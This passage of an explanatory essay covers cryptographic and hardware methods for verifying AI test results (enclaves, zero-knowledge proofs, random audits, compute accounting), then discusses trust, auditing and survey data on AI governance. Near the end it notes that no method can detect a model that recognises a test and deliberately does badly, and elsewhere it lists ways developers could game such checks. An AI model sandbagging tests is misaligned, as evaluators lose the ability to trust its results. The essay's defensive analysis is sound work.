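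1. The enclave starts from published software and creates a new encryption key. The hardware signs a statement that identifies both.
2. The company and the tester check this statement, then use the key to encrypt M and T. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
3. The enclave runs T on M and releases a single overall score. Neither side sees the other's files.
4. The hardware signs a second statement linking the score to the fingerprints of M, T and the scoring program. This statement goes into a public log.
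5. Anyone can check the signature using the hardware vendor's public key.

The prototype ran a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on Amazon's hardware. Processing 100,000 tokens, or word fragments, cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs AI models. Most of the difference came from using an ordinary processor, which made the work about 22 times as expensive. The enclave then roughly doubled the cost. The prototype was also about 100 times slower than the GPU. At these rates, 1,000 test conversations of 1,000 tokens each would cost $58 but take more than six days. Schnabl and colleagues think that enclaves on GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times.

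The result is only as reliable as the hardware. A vendor that misused its signing key could certify a test that never took place, and researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves. Running the audit on hardware from several vendors would let people choose which signature to believe. But each vendor's enclave would then hold M and T, and a flaw in any one could leak both.

The prototype also had to compress the model to fit it into memory, which lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 58.9 to 51.4 percent. The design lets a company test a compressed version and serve the full one, with a signed record that the compressed version came from the full one. This could make a test of dangerous knowledge misleading, because the full model may have more of that knowledge than the version that passed.

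### Proving a result mathematically

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing else. If *C* is the published fingerprint, the company would prove that it has a model M for which

fingerprint(M) = *C* and score(M, T) < 5%

Outsiders would not need to trust a hardware vendor, because the proof rests on mathematical assumptions that cryptographers can examine.

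To build the proof, the company runs M on T and writes every step of the calculation as equations between whole numbers. A false result would break at least one equation. Checking them all would take at least as long as running the model, so the checker tests random combinations instead. Two straight lines illustrate the principle. Different lines cross at most once, so if someone falsely claims that two lines are the same, comparing them at one point chosen at random from a billion will almost certainly show that they differ. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that real proofs reduce an enormous sum through a series of random challenges, each halving the number of terms left.

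Keeping a model's weights secret takes extra work, because each ordinary proof reveals a little about the calculation. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a fast proof system that does not prevent this leakage, and estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model's weights. The system therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

A zero-knowledge proof does not hide the test questions from the company, which needs them to run the model. The company must therefore publish the model's fingerprint before it sees the questions, so that it cannot retrain the model to pass. But it could still train its next model on them, so the tester would need new questions each time. An enclave allows a tester to reuse the same questions because it keeps them hidden from the company.

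*zkLLMPoT* (2026) comes close to a zero-knowledge proof of a test result. Its method proves that a model with a published fingerprint reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor. For a 13-billion-parameter model and one 512-token input, Xia and colleagues report that the operations the method covers took 131 seconds to prove and less than half a second to check. The speed trials used artificial numbers as inputs, so they show how long such a proof would take but do not certify any real model.

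### What proofs cost

Most other systems prove that a particular model produced a particular output. The first two rows of the table come from the survey by Xia and colleagues, except for the time to check the Llama 2 proof, which comes from *TensorCommitments* (2026). The third row comes from Solberg. The last row is for FlashProve, an open-source prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026.

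| Model | Parameters | Time to prove 1,000 tokens | Time to check a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.1 billion | about 345 seconds | 1–4 seconds |
| Llama 2 | 13 billion | about 390 seconds | about 4 seconds |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | about 23 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | about 9 seconds | about 17 seconds |

The times are not directly comparable because the systems used different hardware and security settings. The proof for GPT-2 ran without a GPU, and the proof system for Llama 2 dates from 2024. Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for any one token, so it takes less computation to prove than its size suggests. Even so, progress has been fast. The only earlier proof for Maverick took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*.

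At FlashProve's speed, proving 1,000 test conversations of about 1,000 tokens each would take roughly two and a half hours on a single GPU. The proofs would total 19 gigabytes, and an ordinary computer would need almost five hours to check them. A developer could easily do this for an important test. Proving every conversation with the public would be far harder, because a proof takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model. Proving one randomly chosen reply in a thousand would add about 7 to 10 percent to the developer's computing.

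These proofs also leave gaps. AI models normally calculate with rounded decimals, and the results can vary slightly between machines, so FlashProve and Sable each prove a whole-number version of the model. Solberg reports that the most likely token differed between FlashProve's version and the original at 6.8 percent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 percent in another. A score proved for the whole-number version may therefore differ from the score of the model that people use. By default, a FlashProve proof also covers only the token that follows a passage. An optional setting covers every token in a reply, but to a looser standard.

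Proofs about training take much longer to produce. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of a limited form of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. That is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. A company could not realistically use this method to prove that it had never trained a frontier model on T.

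### Whether users get the model that passed

A company can test one model and serve another. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways to save money that a customer would struggle to notice, such as switching to a smaller model at busy times, dropping earlier parts of a conversation or reusing an old answer. Fingerprints can link the test to the product. If the public log records that the model with fingerprint *C* passed, and each reply carries evidence that the same model produced it, users know they are getting the tested model.

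In the scheme of Schnabl and colleagues, the company also serves the model from an enclave, which runs a model only if its fingerprint is in the log. FlashProve instead attaches a proof to the reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could expose a routing service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, or an attacker who tampers with replies. They could also help independent evaluators confirm that they are testing the model the public uses.

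Another approach uses less computation by keeping records and checking only a few of them. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTune, a system for customers who pay a company to fine-tune a secret model on their data. The company publishes a fingerprint of the original model. During training and when the model later answers questions, the company saves the numbers that pass between blocks of the calculation and sends the customer fingerprints of those numbers. The customer can then pick blocks for an enclave to recalculate and compare with the saved numbers. Each block covers only a small part of the model, so the enclave never has to hold the whole model. The customer sees the result of the comparison but not the weights.

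The company does not know in advance which blocks the customer will pick. If it cheated in a share *f* of the blocks and the customer checks *k* at random, the chance of catching it is about

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

Sixty random checks would have a 95 percent chance of catching a company that cheated in one block out of 20, but only a 6 percent chance if it cheated in one block out of 1,000. Random checks are therefore good at exposing a company that cuts corners everywhere to save money, but much weaker at detecting a small, deliberate change, such as a hidden instruction that makes the model misbehave in rare cases.

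Other systems add even less overhead but prove less. *IMMACULATE* (2026) estimates that a provider would need to store only about a kilobyte per token for random audits, and could delete the records if no user requested an audit in time. The method in *TensorCommitments* adds about 1 percent to the time a 13-billion-parameter model takes to answer but does not prove that the whole calculation was correct.

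Song proposes random checks for companies that keep their models secret, using zero-knowledge proofs in place of an enclave. The company would also commit to its hidden instructions and its method of choosing words. But at the default settings, it could replace just under half the tokens in every reply and still pass. Lowering this limit to a tenth of the tokens would require about 6.6 times as much computation for the proofs. The default is strict enough to catch a company that swaps the whole model, but it could miss a change of a few words that turns a refusal into dangerous advice.

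A matching fingerprint also does not show that the safeguards around the model are running. A separate filter for dangerous requests is not part of M's weights, so M's fingerprint would stay the same if the company switched the filter off. The gap in Anthropic's safeguard classifier that went unnoticed for eleven months could have occurred even if every reply had come with a valid proof. To show that the filter was running, the company would also have to commit to it and prove that each request had passed through it.

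Sealed hardware can also help protect privacy, which worries many people more than the choice of model. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes research on encrypting users' data so that a server can read it only after proving that it is running approved software. Outsiders would still need to know what that software does with the data.

### Combining checks on international agreements

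A government that has agreed to limit its AI development will want to know that its rivals are doing the same. Proofs about one model cannot reveal another in a secret data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives inspectors two tasks. They must confirm that declared uses of AI chips follow the rules and that there are no large undeclared uses.

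They propose six layers of verification:

| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Record what the chips run | Chips may have flaws or come from suppliers that one side distrusts |
| Network taps | Compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Need secure devices that nobody has yet built |
| Power meters and other sensors | Check that declared work accounts for the chips' activity | Need separate, trusted computers to repeat some of the work |
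| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report violations | Fail if few people know and all stay loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Reveal inconsistent accounts | Fail if staff lie well |
| National intelligence | Look for hidden sites and activity | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues think each layer could eventually verify an agreement by itself, so the others would still work if one failed. The three layers that rely on people could start with little preparation. A determined government could probably evade the technical layers until researchers solve several engineering problems. The layers are not fully independent, since a small and loyal team could defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

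The sensors would support what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in 30 days. If inspectors confirm that permitted work used 7 million, the remaining 200,000 are too few for a forbidden training run that needs a million. But five such data centres would together have enough, and companies are getting better at spreading training across several sites, so inspectors would have to add up the unexplained hours at all of them. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspections could often stand in for technology that is not ready. That would require governments to let foreign inspectors into some of their most sensitive buildings.

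### What each method proves about the claim

"Model M scored below 5 percent on test T" combines several claims, and no method covers them all.

| Part of the claim | Fingerprints alone | Test in an enclave | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| M and T have not changed since the company and the tester published the fingerprints | Proved once someone sees the files | Proved if the hardware is sound | Proved |
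| M produced the answers | Open | Proved if the hardware is sound | Proved for the whole-number version of M |
| The score was below 5% | Open | Proved if the hardware is sound | Proved if the proof includes the scoring |
| The company did not train M on T | Open | Open if T had leaked earlier | Open, unless the company published M's fingerprint before it could see T |
| The company did not hide worse results | Open | Proved only if the log records every attempt | Open |
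| Users get M | Open | Proved only if M also serves them from an enclave | Proved only if replies carry proofs too |
| A score below 5% is safe enough | Open | Open | Open |

Because a model's answers vary from one run to the next, a company could publish a valid but misleading proof by repeating a test and hiding the failed attempts. Suppose a model must help with fewer than 5 percent of requests to pass, and M's true rate is 6 percent. On 1,000 requests, M still has about an 8 percent chance of passing by luck. If the company runs the test 20 times, M has about an 80 percent chance of passing at least once, and the company could then publish a proof of that run alone. To prevent this, the enclave could record each attempt in the public log before it begins, or the tester could fix the random numbers that determine M's answers.

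These methods prove that a company ran a test and got a certain result, but not that it was the right test. Because T is secret, outsiders cannot tell from its fingerprint whether it contains 1,000 difficult requests or ten easy ones, and even a perfect proof of a score on an easy test is poor evidence of safety. Nor can any of these methods detect that M recognised the test and deliberately did badly. Baker and colleagues point out that agreements between governments have the same limitation. Even if inspectors can prove that a model scored below a limit, somebody must show separately that the limit addresses the danger.

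### What a non-expert could check

Software could check proofs for users, since almost nobody would do it by hand. An app might show a green mark when the fingerprint attached to a reply matches one in the public log and the proof is valid, much as a web browser checks a site's security certificate. With FlashProve, the check would take an ordinary computer about 17 seconds and require no access to the model. The user would learn that the reply came from the model that took test T, but not whether T was a good test.

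The user would also depend on people they have never met. Programmers must write the app correctly, cryptographers must find no flaw in the proof system, and the tester must describe T honestly. If the system uses an enclave, the hardware vendor must keep its signing key safe. FlashProve's developers, who built it with help from Claude, reduced one of these risks by having a computer check the mathematical proofs of its main security guarantees. According to Solberg, those proofs cover the method, but the programs that implement it have only been through ordinary testing.

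Anyone can repeat the check on a valid proof, which is one advantage it has over an auditor's report. A university, a newspaper or a consumer organisation could write its own checking program and publish the results for people who would never run one themselves. If a company's proof were invalid, one competent and honest checker could show this to all the others. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR could check the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

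## Whether verification can replace trust

If anyone can recheck a proof about a model, people have to rely much less on the developer's word, and with enough checks of this kind they might not need to trust AI companies at all. Some philosophers see checking as the opposite of trust, and some scholars of auditing warn that checks can become empty routine. Others argue that the public responds to institutions and hardly at all to evidence. If they are right, better evidence might make AI safer without making people trust it more, and more trust may not be worth pursuing for its own sake.

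### How much trust remains after checking

People who won't take a developer's word can turn to an auditor, but then they have to trust the auditor, or an overseer who inspects the auditor's work. Mathematical proofs shift that trust to the people who wrote the software and designed the test. In *Trust and Antitrust*, the philosopher Annette Baier noted that even workers who cooperate only under threat have to trust "the overseer with his whip" to do his part.

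This regress means that checking cannot eliminate the need for trust, but it can greatly reduce it. Suppose a developer's safety claim has a 30 percent chance of being false. Anyone who believes the claim without checking has the same chance of being misled. Suppose a check depends on a tester, a cryptographer, a chip maker and a programmer, each with a 90 percent chance of doing honest and competent work. If one failure is enough to let a false claim through, the check is sound 0.9⁴ of the time, or about 66 percent, and the chance of being misled falls to 0.30 × 0.34, or about 10 percent. If an equally reliable rival repeats each party's work and would expose a failure, each part of the check fails only 1 percent of the time, and the chance of being misled falls to about 1 percent.

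These figures assume that the four checkers fail independently of each other and of the developer. A dishonest developer would look for the weakest checker or try to pay one, so the real benefit depends heavily on who chooses the checkers.

It also helps to depend on people who have little to gain from a false result. Baier describes shoppers who learn that someone has poisoned food in a shop. They no longer trust the other customers, but they can still rely on security guards to deter poisoners and on the shopkeeper's concern for profits. A rival cryptographer who would become famous by breaking a proof is useful for the same reason. Baier would call this reliance, not trust, because it does not require anyone's goodwill. It still requires a willingness to depend on someone, but that willingness is easier to justify.

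Some of what people entrust to a developer is not a claim that anyone could check. Baier describes trust as letting someone else care for something valuable, with some discretion over how to do it. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple exceeds that discretion, even if she means well and few parents would think to forbid it. AI companies also make decisions that no test covers, such as whether to delay a release because an engineer found something odd the night before. Outsiders can examine the decision afterwards, but at the time they depend on the company's judgement.

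### Whether checking damages trust

Baier defined trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". She later called it "an alternative to vigilance and reliance on the threat of sanctions" in the lecture series *Trust* (Baier, 1991). A wife who counts on her husband's fidelity because she controls the money and has reliable spies does not trust him. Trusting someone means letting them decide how to look after one's interests and waiting a while before asking them to explain how they did it. Baier thought that demanding this explanation at the wrong time was one way trust goes wrong.

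ELCA's *The Moral Weight of Trust* quotes a 1992 article in which Baier wrote that only those with "limited knowledge" of others can trust them, so an all-knowing god could not trust anyone. If Baier is right, complete verification of AI companies would leave no room for trust. But this is a point about what the word means, and people who were safe without needing to trust anyone would have lost little. Verification would pose a more serious problem if it made those being checked behave worse.

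In a 2006 experiment by the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld, one player chose how much to do for another, who could first impose a minimum. Most players did less when the other player imposed a minimum than when they were free to choose, although a high enough minimum could still benefit the player who imposed it.

With AI, this danger lies mostly inside the companies. Engineers who would have reported anything worrying might report only what is on an auditor's checklist. There is less trust to damage between the public and the developers, since about three-quarters of Americans already have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Baier also thought that trust between people requires working institutions, and that even good marriages depend on divorce courts, schools and regulatory agencies.

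Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, worried instead that checks may stop detecting anything. His book *The Audit Society* described how, from the early 1980s, auditing in Britain and North America spread from company accounts to medicine, technology, the environment and teaching. Power attributed this to political demands for accountability and argued that many audits had become rituals. Auditors often examined an organisation's records of its own controls instead of the work itself, and organisations changed how they worked to be easier to audit. An AI company could similarly keep perfect minutes of safety meetings at which nobody asked a difficult question.

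The old pollution audits in Gujarat fit this description well, but auditors reported much more truthfully once researchers changed how they were chosen, paid and checked. The audits had therefore been a ritual because of how they were designed, and better rules largely fixed the problem.

Power's later work is also less pessimistic. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2019) argues that auditing does not inherently undermine an organisation's values and may strengthen them. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024), a retrospective chapter, offers that model as an answer to critics of the original book. If AI audits became routine and no company ever failed one, people would have reason to suspect that the audits were a ritual, unless the auditors had shown that they could catch planted faults.

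### Whether the public trusts institutions or evidence

Knowles and Richards argue that people encounter AI as an institution, meaning the whole system of rules and enforcement around it, and that public trust in AI therefore does not come from evidence about particular systems. Drawing on the sociologist Anthony Giddens, they say the public needs to see three things: enforced norms, authorities with real power that are subject to checks, and recognisable signs of what counts as trustworthy AI. A regulator could provide some of this by publicly withdrawing a harmful system. Decisions about particular systems could also build up into something like case law.

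Knowles and Richards think that explaining to the public how AI works has "no direct role" in building trust. They think it might even reduce trust, by suggesting that people ought to work out for themselves which systems are safe. Companies in the Singapore experiment gained trust by offering explanations, but participants never read any. They may have been responding to a sign of openness, much as Knowles and Richards would expect. The argument is conceptual, and Knowles and Richards offer no survey data to support it.

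In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 to find out what kind of authority over AI they want. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would develop the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the chance that people chose a proposal.

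| | Safety over innovation | Government over technology firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven countries | +12.5 | +2.9 | +2.9 |
| Brazil | +9.3 | −2.6 | +4.6 |
| China | +1.3* | +10.5 | −4.0 |
| Germany | +21.0 | +5.7 | +4.2 |
| India | +3.0* | +1.6* | +5.4 |
| South Africa | +14.2 | −3.0* | +7.0 |
| United Kingdom | +22.2 | +5.2 | +3.4 |
| United States | +16.8 | +2.8 | +0.4* |

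\* Not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

People cared much more about what the rules were for than about who wrote them. When one proposal came from a government and the other from technology firms, the overall figures imply that people split about 53 to 47 in favour of the government. When one aimed at safety and the other at innovation, the split was about 61 to 39. The preference for government was clear in policing (4.6 points) and warfare (3.4 points) but almost absent in the workplace (0.6 points). It was also 3 to 4 points stronger for the second and third topics a person considered than for the first, which implies it was close to zero at the start.

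Support for regulation averaged 5.28 out of 7 and did not depend significantly on whether people trusted their government. These results only modestly support Knowles and Richards's argument, because the proposals specified who would develop the rules but not whether anyone would enforce them, and the experiment measured preferences rather than trust.

Americans may want oversight of AI without having an overseer in mind. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 US adults, in which 78 percent rated the importance of monitoring the most capable AI systems at least 6 out of 10. But when respondents were asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate such systems, their most common answer was "None of the above". Sargent and colleagues interpret this as having no opinion, though some respondents may have distrusted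 every candidate. More than half of those who chose one of the listed candidates picked a multinational or public-private partnership. That fits with spreading trust among parties that can watch each other, but the question was about running AI systems, not auditing them.

If trust depends on institutions, it matters whether people can tell good institutions from bad ones. Norris (2022), in *Trust in Government Redux*, compared public trust in political institutions in about 80 societies with expert ratings of corruption, the rule of law and government effectiveness. People trusted their institutions more where the ratings were better in societies with free media, but not in those that restricted information. In both, people who thought there was little corruption were more trusting. People therefore seem to base trust on what they believe about their institutions, and those beliefs may have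 little connection to the facts where governments control the news.

The study found correlations, which do not prove that free media cause better-founded trust. But the results suggest that evidence and institutions are not really alternatives. Most people do not need to read an audit of an AI company if journalists, researchers and political opponents can read it and publicise a bad result.

### Whether raising trust is a proper aim

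The usual argument for raising trust is that distrust wastes useful technology. *In Praise of Skepticism* (Norris, 2022) notes that people commonly credit trust with helping markets, organisations and governments to work. People also lose out when they distrust a good AI system. People who rejected the more accurate model in the Dietvorst experiments stood to earn less, and a patient who refuses an accurate diagnostic system might lose much more.

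Knowles and Richards object to treating trust as a means to adoption, arguing that this makes trustworthiness seem less important than companies' ability to persuade or even trick people into using AI. They also think distrust has "rhetorical power", because it draws attention to the ways AI falls short of a society's values. Baier likewise held that trust is good only if the enterprise it serves is good. When the enterprise is bad, destroying the trust can be the right thing to do. Members of a death squad may trust one another completely and deserve that trust, and a firm with a friendly family atmosphere can exploit its workers for years before anyone notices.

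Lundgren and Tallberg's survey gives some support to the idea that distrust leads to reform. Other things being equal, people who considered AI a high risk rated their support for regulation about 0.6 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who considered it a low risk. But trust in technology firms made no significant difference, so the demand for rules may come more from fear of the technology than from distrust of the companies. Distrust also puts little commercial pressure on companies if improving would not reduce it.

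A third view is that the only proper aim is calibration, so that people trust AI as much as it deserves. Norris treats both credulous trust and blanket suspicion as errors. This view does not assume in advance that the public trusts AI too little or too much. But calibration is not enough by itself, because people who place no trust in dangerous AI systems are already well calibrated, yet would be better off with systems that deserved more trust.

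### Strict checks with distrust, and weak checks with trust

Suppose two countries each have 600 safe AI systems and 400 unsafe ones, and allow only those that pass a check. One country has the strict certifier from the earlier example, and the other has the lax one. Both certifiers pass 570 safe systems, but the strict one passes 80 unsafe systems and the lax one passes 360. The country with the strict certifier has a distrustful public that uses only 30 percent of the approved systems, while the other country's trusting public uses 90 percent. Each safe system in use does one unit of good, and each unsafe one does three units of harm. The table shows the net benefit in each country, and what it would be if the two publics were swapped.

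| | Distrustful public (uses 30%) | Trusting public (uses 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Strict checks | 171 − 72 = +99 | 513 − 216 = +297 |
| Weak checks | 171 − 324 = −153 | 513 − 972 = −459 |

The country with strict checks is better off despite its distrustful public, but it gets only a third of the benefit it could have, so the argument for raising trust is sound there. In the country with weak checks, raising trust would be harmful, and distrust would cut the loss by two-thirds. No level of trust would produce a benefit there, so its public would do best to use no AI at all, which would mean giving up 570 safe systems that nobody can tell from the unsafe ones.

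The result also depends on how much harm an unsafe system does. If it does *h* units of harm, more use is beneficial with strict checks when 80*h* is less than 570, which means *h* must be below about 7.1. With weak checks, *h* must be below about 1.6. If unsafe systems did ten times as much harm as safe ones did good, even the country with strict checks would be better off using less AI.

The country with strict checks mainly needs its people to find out how good the checks are, and Norris's results suggest that free media would help. The country with weak checks has a harder problem, because its public sees no reason to demand better checks and its companies can sell unsafe systems without losing customers. Both the public and the companies may change only after a serious failure.

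This example assumes that people can refuse to use AI. If banks, employers and public agencies make that choice for them, as Knowles and Richards expect, both countries might use 90 percent of approved systems whatever the public thinks. The country with strict checks would get the full 297 units of benefit even if its people remained suspicious. In the other country, people could no longer reduce the harm by refusing to use AI, but distrust could still lead them to vote for stricter checks or sue companies.
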